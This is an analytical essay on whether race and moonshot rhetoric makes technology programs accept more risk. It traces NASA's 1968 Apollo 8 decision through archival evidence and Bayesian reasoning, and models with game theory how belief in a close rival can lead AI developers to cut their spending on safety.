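# Race and Moonshot Rhetoric and Its Effect on Risk-Taking in Technology Programs

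## What race talk and moonshot talk are supposed to do to risk

Politicians, officials and company executives often describe a large technology program as a race against a rival, or as a "moonshot", after the American program that landed astronauts on the Moon in 1969. Both ways of talking come from the Cold War. The Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in 1957 and put the first human into space in April 1961, and American leaders said their country had fallen behind in a "space race". People have since used the same language about airliners, vaccines, self-driving cars and, especially in the last few years, artificial intelligence (AI).

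Critics of race and moonshot talk say that people who think they are in a race, or who have promised something spectacular by a certain date, test less, hurry more and accept more danger than they otherwise would. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn that striving to be first to build AI that matches the most competent humans at most cognitive tasks risks a race to the bottom on safety practices and their regulation. *Against the new space race*, a critique of Cold War language in discussions of AI, adds that such language pressures governments to regulate less.

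If race and moonshot rhetoric itself makes people take more risks, leaders could make the work safer by describing it in other terms. If the risk comes instead from a real competitor or a fixed deadline, changing the rhetoric wouldn't reduce it. Leaders would need an agreement with the competitor or a later deadline, both of which are much harder to get.

### Race framing and moonshot framing

Race framing means describing a technology effort as a contest that one side wins by being first. For example, the US government's *AI Action Plan* of July 2025 opens by declaring the country to be "in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence". *The AI Race Isn't Real*, by the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026), argues that competition in AI has no finish line and that a leader's discoveries soon leak to the followers. Its main example is o1, the first "reasoning" model from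 the American company OpenAI, which came out in September 2024. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a model of the same kind four months later. Even if the paper is right, talk of a race could still be harmful, because people can act on a false description as readily as on a true one.

Moonshot framing means describing an effort as a single bold goal, usually with a date, that justifies exceptional means. President John F. Kennedy supplied the model on May 25, 1961, when he asked Congress to commit the nation to "landing a man on the moon and returning him safely to the earth", and to do so "before this decade is out". A moonshot does not need a rival, so a health ministry could announce a moonshot against a disease. Kennedy did have a rival in mind, though he told Congress in the same speech that the effort was "not merely a race".

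### Words, rivals, dates and money

The effect of race and moonshot rhetoric is hard to isolate because the rhetoric seldom appears alone. In the Kennedy speech reproduced in NASA's *The Decision to Go to the Moon*, it appears within a few paragraphs of real competition, a deadline and money. Real competition means an actual rival whose progress changes what one gains or loses, whatever anyone says about it. Kennedy told Congress that large rocket engines gave the Soviets "many months of lead-time". The deadline was the end of the decade, and the money was $531 million in fiscal 1962 and an estimated seven to nine billion dollars more over the following five years. If an engineer skipped a test in 1966, the speech would be only one of the possible reasons, because the other three had also been present for five years.

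By NASA's account, Kennedy wanted a program that the United States had a strong chance of completing before the Soviet Union. After consulting Vice President Johnson and the head of NASA, he chose a Moon landing because the country had a potential lead there. So the rivalry came first and produced both the goal and the speech. Someone who looked only at the speech and the hurry that followed could easily mistake the speech for the cause of the hurry.

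The same combination appeared in January 2026 in the AI strategy of the Department of War (2026), as the US Defense Department now calls itself. Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that military AI would be a race "for the foreseeable future", and that speed therefore wins. He told commanders to accept that moving too slowly is a greater risk than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI systems whose behavior does not quite match what people intend. He listed test and evaluation among the "blockers" to eliminate and set up a monthly board that can waive any requirement not set by statute. Hegseth thus openly joined race framing to the acceptance of danger, but in the same six pages he also ordered that the newest commercial models reach users within 30 days of public release, required seven flagship projects to give first demonstrations within six months, and pointed to new money from Congress.

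The testers would quite possibly have had less time even if Hegseth had left out the word "race", because a 30-day limit squeezes testing however it is described. He may also have already decided to cut testing and cited the race to explain it. But the memorandum does establish that a senior official gave the race as his reason for taking a risk, and a writer who thinks the words are mere decoration has to explain why he used them.

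Much of the argument about race talk credits the words with effects that other causes, such as competition, could have produced. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes how one company trims its safety testing to release a product sooner, and its competitors feel pressure to do the same. In the end, every company spends less on safety than it would like and holds roughly the same position as before. Competition can lower safety in this way without any race talk.

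Unlike the other factors, money can either increase or reduce risk. Kennedy asked for funds to develop liquid-fuel and solid-fuel boosters side by side until engineers were certain which was better. This was an expensive but fairly careful way to save time. A program with the same deadline and a smaller budget would have had to choose one before knowing which was better.

### Which risk, and how one would see it

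"Risk" here covers at least two things. Safety risk is the chance of hurting people, and program risk is the chance of losing money, hardware or time. One can rise as the other falls. A team that blows up an empty rocket on purpose accepts a large program risk, but may well lower the safety risk for the crew that flies later. When executives praise boldness, they usually mean taking program risk, which is not alarming.

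The confusion starts when someone applies the attitude suited to one kind of risk to the other. In his memorandum, for example, Hegseth wanted rapid iteration "where failure accelerates learning". That is sensible advice for office software, and some of his flagship projects are office software. But another is a network of AI agents for battle management, including "kill chain execution", the steps from finding a target to striking it, where a failure may kill someone.

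Three outcomes would show whether people took more risk: how much they tested before going ahead, how the timeline moved, and what danger they accepted. These don't always change together. A manager with enough money can shorten a schedule without dropping any tests by running them in parallel, and a program can slip by years while its staff still skip the test that mattered. Evidence about a timeline is therefore weak evidence about danger, although writers on both sides often infer one from the other without comment.

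Accepted danger is the hardest of the three to observe. Acceptable risk is the chance of harm at which those in charge will still go ahead, and few programs write that number down. Nuclear power is an exception. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) draw on Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the atomic bomb and later helped found the formal analysis of risk. Following Starr, they distinguish risk tolerance, the amount of risk a society will withstand, from a risk threshold, the level above which somebody has to act. Starr's proposed upper limit for nuclear power was 100 deaths a year per million people, about the level of the ordinary risks of daily life. When a figure like that is on record, observers can at least see whether anyone changes it.

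### What the words might do

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) made an early case against race talk in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*. They treat the narrative of a race and an actual race as distinct sources of danger, including corner-cutting on safety and governance and a greater risk of conflict. They also ask how else to describe the rush to build powerful AI, so as to encourage collaboration. Their claims are more cautious than those others use the paper to support. They acknowledge that the rhetoric reflects real changes, such as research groups competing for a small pool of talented people and governments like China's announcing that they mean to lead. They also describe the risks as potential, arguing that race talk could lead people to cut corners, but they don't show that it has.

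Race rhetoric could affect risk by changing what governments believe. In slides published by the Future of Life Institute (2019), Ó hÉigeartaigh put "Beliefs matter" beside the question of how a race to human-level AI might emerge, and raised the possibility that few could win such a race. A government that believes this will hurry, and its rival will notice and hurry too, creating a race even if there wasn't one before. Arbel and Tokson describe the same process, as does the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), which focuses less on whether the framing is accurate than on its power to become self-fulfilling.

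Race talk is also supposed to raise risk by silencing cautious people, since someone who asks for another month of tests can look like they are helping the enemy. Lopez, in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, reported a speech in which Hegseth called for getting rid of naysayers, by which he meant people whose work puts obstacles in the way of fielding AI quickly. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes a 2025 conference in Shanghai where a Chinese participant said the American plan's opening sentence made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. Both articles report pressure on cautious people, but neither records a test that was skipped as a result.

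Arbel and Tokson add that race talk can matter even when it persuades nobody, because it can give a laboratory "a convenient alibi" for neglecting safety when it already wanted to. They think that without the race, ordinary competition would continue and laboratories would strike a more careful balance. They may be right, but they give no example of a laboratory that changed its testing because of race talk.

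Other writers think such rhetoric mainly describes what is already happening. *Mainframes*, from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, calls the rhetorical framing of AI a "barometer" of public and elite opinion, although it also raises the concern that governments that perceive an arms race may disregard safety. Observers who spoke to The Hill in July 2025 generally thought the Trump administration was not overstating the contest with China. If the contest is real and everyone involved can see it, they would presumably compete just as hard without the rhetoric.

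*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) presents the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other side does, even though both would be better off if both held back. Someone who accepts this model would race regardless of the rival's plans, so telling them that the rival is close changes nothing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject the model because they think racing makes the opponent more likely to race and so is not in one's own interest. If the best choice depends on what one expects the rival to do, leaders who shape that expectation can shape the choice. Even in a prisoner's dilemma, speeches could matter by persuading people that the prize for being first is larger than it is.

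The rival named in the speeches may also be the wrong one. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Ó hÉigeartaigh's later judgment that the American story of a race with China began as a fiction and that the actual race is among companies based mostly in the United States. If so, a company's haste could come from competition with those companies even when its executives talk about China.

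Bold goals may also make people more careful. Kennedy saw that the country was taking an extra risk by making its attempt "in full view of the world", and he thought the exposure would raise its standing if it succeeded. It would also make a failure very public. His goal required the crew to survive, and he justified part of the spending on unmanned flights by the need to keep the first astronaut alive. Khlaaf and Myers West supply some support by noting that Starr, who was not a dove, worked out strict limits for nuclear power in the middle of a nuclear arms race. The support is indirect because the superpowers were racing to build weapons, and the limits were for power stations. Fear of public embarrassment also encourages care only when the public can see failures. It can see a rocket explode on live television, but a poorly tested AI system may do harm that nobody traces back to it.

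### From a speech to a decision

A speech can put people in danger only by influencing later decisions. Staff may come to believe that a rival is close behind. That belief can rest on poor evidence, since indexes that rank countries on AI often compare things that are not alike (Chatham House, 2023). A leader may set a deadline, and managers may turn it into schedule pressure, which is pressure on staff to meet a deadline or keep up a rate of output. Engineers or their superiors may then lower their risk estimates to fit the launch plan. Outside bodies that must approve the program may rush their reviews or make them less strict.

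Lawmakers can also weaken the rules for everybody at once. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes the arms race frame as a political tool that holds back regulation at home and reduces international agreements to statements of principle.

Any of these steps can fail. Dates slip, reviewers refuse, and some engineers ignore what politicians say. Each step's apparent effect could also have another cause. For example, an estimate may be too low because the engineers had little data, even if nobody pressured them. Only the path through the rules can affect risk without influencing the people who build the technology. An engineer who thinks race talk is nonsense may still release a poorly tested product because a legislature that believed the talk never required the test.

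## How to tell whether the words changed a decision

In August 1968, NASA managers changed Apollo 8 from a test in Earth orbit to the first crewed flight to the Moon. It launched that December on a Saturn V, a rocket that had never carried a crew. Historians who have studied the agency's files have mostly attributed the change to delays in the lunar module, though popular accounts often say NASA did it to beat the Soviet Union. The fact that NASA was in a race when its managers took this risk doesn't show that the race caused the decision, because they might have taken the same risk without it.

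### The difference to estimate

The effect of race or moonshot framing on a decision is a difference between two chances:

effect = P(decision | framing, rival, date, budget) − P(decision | no framing, same rival, date, budget)

P stands for probability, and the bar means "given". Suppose that, with the same rival, deadline and money, officials would skip a certain test 30% of the time when their leaders talk of a race and 20% of the time when their leaders don't. Then the talk adds ten percentage points to the chance of skipping the test.

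To measure how race or moonshot framing affected a decision, we would have to compare what officials decided with what they would have decided without the framing and with everything else the same. Nobody can observe this second decision, called the counterfactual. For example, Americans in 1968 had heard Kennedy's speech, and we can't observe the same year without it. Every research design therefore uses a substitute for the counterfactual, and the quality of the design depends on how closely the substitute matches it.

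Kennedy's speech set the end-of-decade deadline, so a comparison that holds that deadline fixed leaves out any effect the speech had by creating it. Someone who thinks race talk made NASA hurry by giving it a deadline is asking about a larger effect, and would have to show that without the talk the deadline would have been later or absent.

NASA was already planning a lunar landing before Kennedy's 1961 speech. NASA's *Project Apollo* reprints the minutes of a May 1959 meeting at which George Low, then in charge of human spaceflight at headquarters, recommended a landing as the long-range goal, partly because it would be "easier to sell". By the end of that year the landing was in the agency's ten-year plan. In 1961 Kennedy added a date and a great deal of money.

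### What to count

Some outcomes are documented, so one can compare the tests a program planned with the tests it flew. NASA had planned four crewed flights before a landing, lettered C to F. The C flight would test the main spacecraft in low Earth orbit, D would add the lunar module (the lander), E would take both farther from Earth, and F would take both into orbit around the Moon. NASA then made Apollo 8 an extra flight, "C-prime", and dropped E. The number of crewed flights before the landing was still four, so counting flights would miss the change.

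Days of evaluation are easy to count once you choose the start and end dates. Low, who by 1968 was managing the Apollo spacecraft program in Houston, proposed the Moon flight to his center's director on August 9. Thomas Paine, by then NASA's acting administrator, approved it 94 days later, on November 11. But the program's senior managers had endorsed it within five days, and a critic could fairly call those five days the real period of deliberation.

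Waivers, which are formal permissions to depart from a requirement, and similar reversals are also candidates. Low wrote on August 16 that he was approving spacecraft changes that the program's control board had recently and firmly rejected. He didn't tell the staff concerned why the changes were now necessary.

A written limit on risk would be the best evidence, but Apollo 8 had none. When reporters asked for the odds, Samuel Phillips, the Air Force general who directed the Apollo program, refused to calculate "a set of probability numbers". Later writers have had to rely on recollections. Smithsonian magazine's *To Boldly Go* reports that the astronauts thought they might have only a one-in-three chance of success. According to Lambright (1998), in *Case Studies in NASA High-Technology Risk Assessment and Management*, the astronaut William Anders would have flown with a two-in-three chance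 of coming back, and thought the real odds were a good bit better.

Overruled objections are useful evidence, but researchers who only count them, without reading them, can mistake a trade-off between risks for recklessness. Before the 1969 landing, the biologist Wolf Vishniac protested that the program's "irresistible progress" was sweeping aside the quarantine rules meant to keep any lunar organisms from reaching Earth. One disputed change let the returning crew leave their capsule at sea instead of waiting inside until a crane had lifted it aboard ship. Homer Newell of NASA told a worried senator that a crane had dropped the Apollo 9 capsule back into the water, and that the government's own committee on contamination had approved the change. NASA accepted what it judged a very small risk to everyone to spare the three astronauts an obvious one.

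The usual way to measure the framing is to have two people independently read speeches and internal documents and mark every passage that presents the program as a contest. They should not know how the decision turned out, and they should mark plain reports about a rival ("the Soviets launched a capsule") separately from appeals to beat it. The documents must also be older than the decision. For example, *Time* magazine ran a "Race for the Moon" cover in early December 1968 (The Space Review, *Spooky Apollo*, 2018), but NASA had announced the Apollo 8 flight weeks earlier, so the cover can't have caused that decision.

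The audience also matters, because race rhetoric could have changed an engineering decision only if it reached the people who made it. James Webb, NASA's administrator, told a congressional committee in May 1967 that Apollo was providing a capability the country had needed since the Soviet successes of 1957 and 1961. Eighteen months later, Phillips (1968), in *Apollo 8 Mission Selection*, set out the case for and against the Moon flight for his superior without mentioning the Soviet Union. The closest he came was saying that success would be "a significant new international achievement". Someone who coded only the testimony would conclude that race talk was pervasive at NASA.

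### Four designs

Random assignment is the cleanest way to isolate the effect of a label. Researchers give everyone the same decision, with the same rival, deadline and budget, but randomly choose who reads the word "race". Any reliable difference between the groups must come from the word. However, volunteers in an experiment may not decide the way an engineer would with a boss, a reputation and eighteen months of test data.

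Comparing a program before and after leaders start calling it a race, alongside a similar program that isn't called one, stays closer to real programs. Suppose the average safety review falls from 60 days to 40 in the first program and from 60 to 55 in the second. The estimated effect is the difference between the 20-day and 5-day drops, or 15 days. That estimate is right only if the two programs would otherwise have changed by the same amount, which is seldom likely because leaders tend to give the stirring speech to the program they care about most, and to give it a deadline and money in the same month. Hegseth's memorandum of January 2026 contained both the race language and the 30-day limit for new AI models, so a later fall in testing time would reflect their combined effect.

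One can also compare rivals in the same race. In the autumn of 1968 the Soviet Union sent two uncrewed Zond capsules, each able to carry cosmonauts, around the Moon. Zond 5 brought its turtles and flies back alive in September, but Zond 6 lost its air on the way home in November and crashed. The Soviets never sent anyone beyond Earth orbit. Two programs in the same race made opposite choices, which is good evidence that a race doesn't force anyone to launch. It is weak evidence about the effect of words, because the programs also differed in hardware. NASA's capsule had just spent eleven days in orbit without serious trouble, while the Soviet one kept failing on its return.

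Process tracing tests a causal claim about a single case by asking which documents and events each explanation predicts. The likelihood ratio is the chance that a piece of evidence would turn up if an explanation were true, divided by the chance that it would turn up if the explanation were false. A ratio of 3 is decent support, a ratio of 1 doesn't favor either side, and a ratio of one third is decent evidence against. Process tracing can show why one program did one thing, but not how often talk of a race has such an effect, and it depends on what people wrote down and kept.

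### Disasters and hindsight

People usually start asking about race rhetoric after a disaster, which is a bad way to choose cases. Suppose leaders talk of a race in eight out of ten large programs and the talk has no effect. About eight out of ten disasters will still have been preceded by such talk, and readers of a book about those disasters will be likely to blame it. A better method is to choose programs by how their leaders spoke beforehand, and to include programs that succeeded and programs that decided to wait.

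Apollo 8 shows how an outcome can affect the way people judge the decision behind it. Lambright, writing thirty years after the crew came home, calls it "a textbook example of a successful risk-management decision". Had the crew died in lunar orbit, an inquiry would have begun with the same papers as evidence of a bad decision. *Newsweek* had a cover ready with the words "Apollo Tragedy". George Mueller, the head of human spaceflight, was willing to take risks and had pushed NASA to fly the whole Saturn V rocket on its first test, but he warned in November 1968 that if the flight failed, people would say that anyone should have known better. Phillips likewise listed, among the consequences of failure, that critics could call the mission "precipitous and unconservative". Whether the decision was sound depends on what these men knew in 1968, so the engine's success on Christmas Day is little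 evidence that it was.

### How Apollo 8 came to go to the Moon

The lunar lander that Apollo 8 was to test reached Florida in June 1968 with a long list of faults. In notes he dictated at the time, Low said NASA could be sure of a landing within the decade only if that test flight took place before the end of the year. By August 7 he feared that problems with the lander might delay it to February or March, and he asked Christopher Kraft, who ran flight operations, whether Apollo 8 could go into lunar orbit without a lander.

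Apollo Explorer's *Proposal for a Lunar Orbit Mission*, a chapter of NASA's history of the Apollo spacecraft, traces the idea of an early lunar flight to late 1967, when Low and Kraft wanted one to learn about navigation, communications and temperature control far from Earth. In the spring of 1968, planners in Houston tried to redirect the E flight to the neighborhood of the Moon.

On the morning of August 9, Kraft told Low that the flight was feasible. By 2:30 that afternoon they were in Huntsville, Alabama, with Robert Gilruth, the director of the Houston center, and Deke Slayton, who assigned the astronauts. They met with Wernher von Braun, whose team had built the rocket, and the heads of the launch site and the program. Low told the group that, as things stood, the lander couldn't fly before the middle of March. Kraft insisted that the crew orbit the Moon rather than just loop around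 it, because only an orbit would give them the information they needed for a landing. They agreed to keep the plan secret and gave it the cover name "Sam's Budget Exercise".

Paine, then the deputy administrator, heard the case in Washington on August 14. He pointed out that the same people had recently been unsure whether to put a crew on the rocket at all. He went around the table asking for objections and got none. Slayton called the plan the only chance of reaching the Moon before the end of 1969. Von Braun said that once they had decided to put men on the rocket, it didn't matter how far they went. Gilruth thought the plan had the least risk of any Apollo plan. Low's notes of the discussion contain nothing about the Soviet Union.

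Webb and Mueller were at a conference in Vienna. Mueller was unenthusiastic at first, and Webb was shocked and inclined to refuse. After a seven-page cable from Paine, Webb allowed the managers on August 16 to plan a lunar flight but not to mention it in public. NASA would make the final decision after Apollo 7, the first crewed flight of the redesigned spacecraft, which flew successfully from October 11 to 22.

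On November 10 the heads of the contractors gave their opinions. Nearly all favored lunar orbit, according to the list reproduced in Apollo Explorer's *The Apollo 8 Decision*. Walter Burke of McDonnell Douglas preferred a simpler loop around the Moon, since only one crew had flown the spacecraft. Paine approved the orbit the next day.

The managers did accept a serious danger, and they wrote it down. Once in lunar orbit, the crew could get home only if a single engine fired, because Apollo 8 had no lander whose engine might have pushed them back in an emergency. Mueller came closest to putting a number on the danger when he told Paine that the engine, across all versions, had failed in 4 of 3,200 firings, or one in 800, and never from a fault characteristic of the current version.

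### The case for a Soviet trigger

Frank Borman, who commanded the flight, gave the best-known account in his 1988 autobiography. He wrote that Slayton called him to Houston in early August and told him privately that the CIA had just learned the Russians planned to fly around the Moon before the end of the year. Slayton said NASA therefore wanted to change the mission.

For a long time, the only evidence was the Apollo 8 crew's word. *Chasing shadows*, by the historian Dwayne Day, then drew attention to a CIA memo from October 1968. Carl Duckett, the agency's deputy director for science and technology, used the memo to list the year's achievements of the center that analyzed foreign missiles and spacecraft. He wrote that the likelihood of a crewed American flight around the Moon in December was "a result of the direct intelligence support" the center had given NASA. The memo dates from the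 same year as the flight, and Duckett was in a position to know what the CIA had told NASA, though not necessarily what NASA had done with it.

There is also little doubt that the managers cared about the rivalry. Kraft later recalled, in coarser words, that everybody wanted to beat the Russians. NASA's *50 Years Ago* (2018) describes the intelligence reports as a complication on top of the late lander. But wanting to win fits either explanation, so the claim worth testing is the narrower one that NASA would not have sent Apollo 8 to the Moon in December without word of a Soviet attempt.

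### The case against

Borman didn't take part in the decision. He was repeating, twenty years later, what Slayton had told him, and he got at least one detail wrong when he wrote that Zond 5 went into lunar orbit. It only flew around the Moon and back. The Space Review's *The Moon in the crosshairs (part 3)* compares his account with Slayton's own autobiography, which covers the decision in a page and a half and never mentions the Russians. Slayton dated the conversation to "Sunday the twelfth", but August 12, 1968, was a Monday, and Low's notes put the conversation on a Saturday. Lambright, however, cites a different book, which Slayton wrote with the astronaut Alan Shepard, among his sources for saying that intelligence agencies had warned NASA. Memoirs like these are only weak evidence of why NASA made the decision.

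The order of events is firmer evidence. Zond 5 flew in mid-September, about a month after Webb had let the planning go ahead, so it can't have prompted the August proposal. It could have contributed to the final approval in November, as could Zond 6, which the Soviets launched on the day the contractors met. Newspapers had covered Zond 4's flight in March. In its estimate of April 4, 1968, the CIA judged a crewed Soviet flight around the Moon unlikely before the second half of the year and more likely in 1969, which would have been a reason for concern but hardly for alarm.

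Some of the managers' choices also fit badly with a rush to get there first. A loop around the Moon would have been enough to beat the Soviets, who could do no more than that themselves, and it would have been safer because the Moon's gravity would have swung the capsule home. Kraft pushed for orbit and, at the time, cited the needs of the later landing. The astronaut Buzz Aldrin later attributed the choice of orbit to competition, though his account is another recollection.

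Webb's behavior is also hard to reconcile with the Soviet explanation. According to Smithsonian magazine, the CIA was briefing him regularly about Soviet plans. If those briefings had produced the flight, he would probably have asked for it, but he was among the last to hear of the plan and came close to turning it down. In early December the Soviets let a good launch opportunity pass, and NASA officials concluded, by Lambright's account, that no cosmonaut was coming. NASA went ahead anyway. The preparations had momentum by then, so its choice to continue is weaker evidence about the August decision than about the December one.

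According to its editors, NASA's collection of documents contains no expression of concern about a Soviet crew arriving first. Secrecy could explain part of that. In September 1968 von Braun telephoned the CIA on a secure line to ask what he could say on the radio about Zond 5, and learned that the large Soviet Moon rocket was still highly classified. *Mouth wide shut*, in The Space Review, uses the call to show that senior NASA people knew things they couldn't repeat. Low had an early memo about a lunar flight destroyed after his superiors had read it. At the meeting of November 11, according to Lambright, someone suggested that the decision should look logical and not like a reaction to the Soviets. The next day Paine told reporters that Soviet intentions had played no part. His denial is very weak evidence, because he would have issued it whether or not it was true.

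Secrecy can't explain everything, however. Newspapers had already reported on Zond 4, so Low could have mentioned it in his private notes without revealing anything.

### Putting numbers on it

Process tracers sometimes make such a judgment explicit with Bayes' rule. They start with the odds they gave the claim before seeing the evidence, then multiply by the likelihood ratio of each piece of evidence to get the new odds. The figures here are invented to show the method, and another reader could reasonably choose others.

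| Evidence | Chance of finding it if NASA needed word of a Soviet attempt | Chance if it didn't | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Soviet plan in NASA's decision records | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.375 |
| CIA memo claiming credit | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.5 |
| Borman's memoir | 0.65 | 0.50 | 1.3 |

The memo gets a modest ratio because an office listing its achievements may claim credit whether or not it deserves it. If the starting odds are even, the final odds are 1 × 0.375 × 1.5 × 1.3, or about 0.73 to 1, which is a probability of 42%.

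If secrecy largely explains why the records don't mention the Soviet news, there might have been a 0.48 chance of that omission even if the news was decisive. The ratio for the records would then rise to 0.6, the odds to 1.17, and the probability to 54%. Changing this one judgment about office habits in 1968 therefore moves the claim from probably false to probably true.

Other choices affect the result just as much. Multiplying the ratios assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent, but Borman wrote his memoir after the press had told the story as a race for two decades. If the memoir adds nothing, the first answer drops from 42% to 36%. Someone who thinks the late lander was reason enough might start at odds of one to three and would finish at 20%. The calculation also leaves out Webb's reluctance and the choice of orbit over a loop, both of which would lower the figure. The late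 lander remains the better explanation. The Space Review's *Artemis 2, Apollo 8, and the problem with history*, written just after Artemis 2 flew around the Moon in 2026, reaches the same conclusion, although it acknowledges that nobody yet knows what the CIA told NASA in the summer of 1968.

Even if the schedule explains the flight, the race was still a cause, because the schedule came from Kennedy's deadline and the deadline came from the rivalry with the Soviet Union. Without the Cold War, there would presumably have been no flight to the Moon that December. But once the deadline was set, NASA had sufficient reason to go whether or not a Soviet crew was getting ready.

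Even if a CIA warning about the Soviets had changed Low's mind, he would have been responding to news of an actual competitor, not to rhetoric. The comparison at the start of this section holds that news fixed. Apollo 8 can show whether a rival's progress altered a decision, but to learn what race talk did, we would need a manager who had the same intelligence and deadline and decided differently after a speech.

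An archival find could still settle the dispute over the trigger. The CIA's own record of what its analysts told Low, Gilruth or Phillips before August 9, 1968, would show whether there was a warning to act on, but not whether the decision depended on it. A paper from the same weeks in which Low or Phillips wrote that Apollo 8 should stay in Earth orbit unless the Soviets were about to go to the Moon would be evidence that it did. If such a paper were twenty times more likely to exist under the Soviet explanation than under the other, finding it would raise the probability of the Soviet explanation from 42% to 94%. A surviving copy of the memo that Low had destroyed might be equally strong evidence for the other explanation, if it gave the same engineering reasons months before anyone worried about a Soviet crewed flight.

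## How belief in a close rival can reduce spending on safety

NASA's managers in 1968 had a real rival and had heard years of speeches about it, so their decisions can't show the effect of the speeches alone. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what other people choose, lets a theorist hold the rival, the budget and the technology fixed and change only what the players believe. Because the players are invented, such a model can show how race talk could make developers less careful, but not that it has actually done so.

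### A race between two developers

Suppose two developers are building the same powerful technology and only the first to finish gets to use it. Each chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is the chance that its version, if it wins, will avoid a disaster. Call one developer's choice x and its rival's y. Safety takes time, so the more careful developer is less likely to win:

chance of winning = 1/2 + (k/2)(y − x)

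The number k measures how much speed decides the race. At k = 0 the winner is a coin toss, however careful anyone is. At k = 2, a developer that is 0.1 less safe than its rival wins 60% of the time. (The chance stops at 0 and at 1.)

Winning safely is worth 1. A disaster is worth 0 to both developers, whoever causes it. A safe win by the rival is worth 1 − e, so e is the cost of losing. A developer with e = 0 doesn't mind who wins, while one with e = 1 thinks a rival's safe success is as bad as a disaster. If p is the chance of winning, then

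expected payoff = p·x + (1 − p)·(1 − e)·y

Now let the developer cut x by a tiny amount d. Its chance of winning rises by (k/2)·d. Whenever that extra chance decides the race, the developer gets its own win, worth x on average, in place of the rival's, worth (1 − e)·y. The gain is therefore (k/2)·d·[x − (1 − e)·y]. But in the cases where it would have won anyway, which have probability p, it is now d more likely to cause a disaster, and that costs p·d. The developer will go on cutting until the gain no longer exceeds the cost:

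(k/2)·[x − (1 − e)·y] = p

An equilibrium is a pair of choices from which neither developer wants to move alone. Since the two are alike, look for one where they choose the same safety. Then y = x and p = 1/2, and the bracket shrinks to e·x:

(k/2)·e·x = 1/2, so x = 1/(ke)

Each further cut brings a smaller gain and a larger loss, so this is the developer's best choice. If ke is below 1, even the first cut from full safety loses more than it gains, and both developers keep safety at 1.

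| k (how much speed decides) | e (cost of losing) | Safety each chooses | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 4 | 1 | 0.25 | 75% |

Both developers are worse off when both cut safety. At k = 2 and e = 1, each can expect a payoff of 0.25, half what it would get if both chose full safety. But if one chooses full safety (1), the other's best reply is 0.75. The best reply to 0.75 is 0.625, the next is 0.5625, and the replies approach 0.5.

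### Where a speech comes in

Developers act on the values of e and k they believe in, whether or not those values are true. "We cannot let them win" is a claim about e, the harm from losing. So is President Trump's "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which Rendall and colleagues quote as part of the American race narrative. If a speech like that persuades both developers that e is 1 rather than 0.5, then at k = 2 they halve their safety, even though neither the technology nor the rival has changed.

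Saying that a race is "neck and neck" raises developers' estimates of k. A developer that is far ahead or far behind gains little by skipping a test, because it will probably win or lose anyway. One that thinks its rival is level may believe that a single skipped test could decide the race. Suppose k is really 2 and e is 0.5, but both developers believe that k is 4. They will choose a safety level of 0.5 instead of 1, and the chance of disaster will rise from 0 to 0.5.

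The speech can raise the risk of disaster even if it persuades only one side. Suppose k is 2 and only the first developer's e rises, from 0.5 to 1. If the rival doesn't notice, it stays at full safety while the first developer drops to 0.75, and the chance of disaster is about 19%. If the rival does notice, it also cuts safety because it now faces a faster opponent. The two settle at safety levels of 0.6 and 0.7, and the chance of disaster is 36%. A speech meant for a home audience can therefore do more harm when people abroad hear it.

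Rhetoric would change nothing if the developers had already made up their minds about their rival's progress. James Webb was getting regular CIA briefings on Soviet plans in 1968, so a politician's speech about the Soviet lead would hardly have altered his estimate of it. Rhetoric also has no effect when ke stays below 1. At k = 2, for example, raising e from 0.2 to 0.4 brings ke only to 0.8, and both developers stay at full safety. If speed doesn't affect who wins, developers gain nothing by hurrying, however much they hate to lose.

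Talk can also make developers more careful. Suppose they come to see a disaster as worse than before, with a payoff of −D instead of 0. Their choice of safety depends on how bad losing is relative to a disaster, so the effective e falls to e/(1 + D). With e = 1 and D = 1 it falls to 0.5, and at k = 2 safety goes back up from 0.5 to 1. Warnings about catastrophe therefore lower the effective e, while warnings about the rival raise it. Hegseth was pushing it up when he told commanders that moving too slowly was a greater risk than imperfect alignment.

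The formula gives only the direction of these effects. Nobody has measured e or k for a real program, and a speech might change either of them a lot or hardly at all.

### When knowing more makes things worse

The two-developer model is similar to, but simpler than, the one in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which any number of teams, n, race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, the highest score wins, and only the winner can cause a disaster. A large μ means that skill matters much more than corner-cutting. When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of μ/(en). With two teams and k = 2/μ, this equals 1/(ke).

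Surprisingly, disaster can become more likely in the model when teams know more about capabilities. With two teams, e = 1 and μ = 2, both choose full safety if nobody knows any capabilities, and the chance of disaster is zero. If each team knows only its own capability, the calculated chance is 33%, because a team that finds it is weak cuts corners to compensate. If everyone knows everything, the chance is 42%. The leader then sets its safety at its lead divided by e, the highest level that still deters the second team from trying to overtake it, so the risk is very high when the teams are closely matched.

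Under the leader's rule, a team that believes its rival is closer chooses less safety. At e = 1, a team that is ahead by 0.5 chooses a safety level of 0.5, but if it wrongly thinks its lead is only 0.1, it chooses 0.1. Armstrong and colleagues assume that teams have correct information, so the case of a mistaken leader extends their model, but the rule depends only on the lead a team thinks it has.

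They also found that extra teams usually raise the danger. The exception is when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

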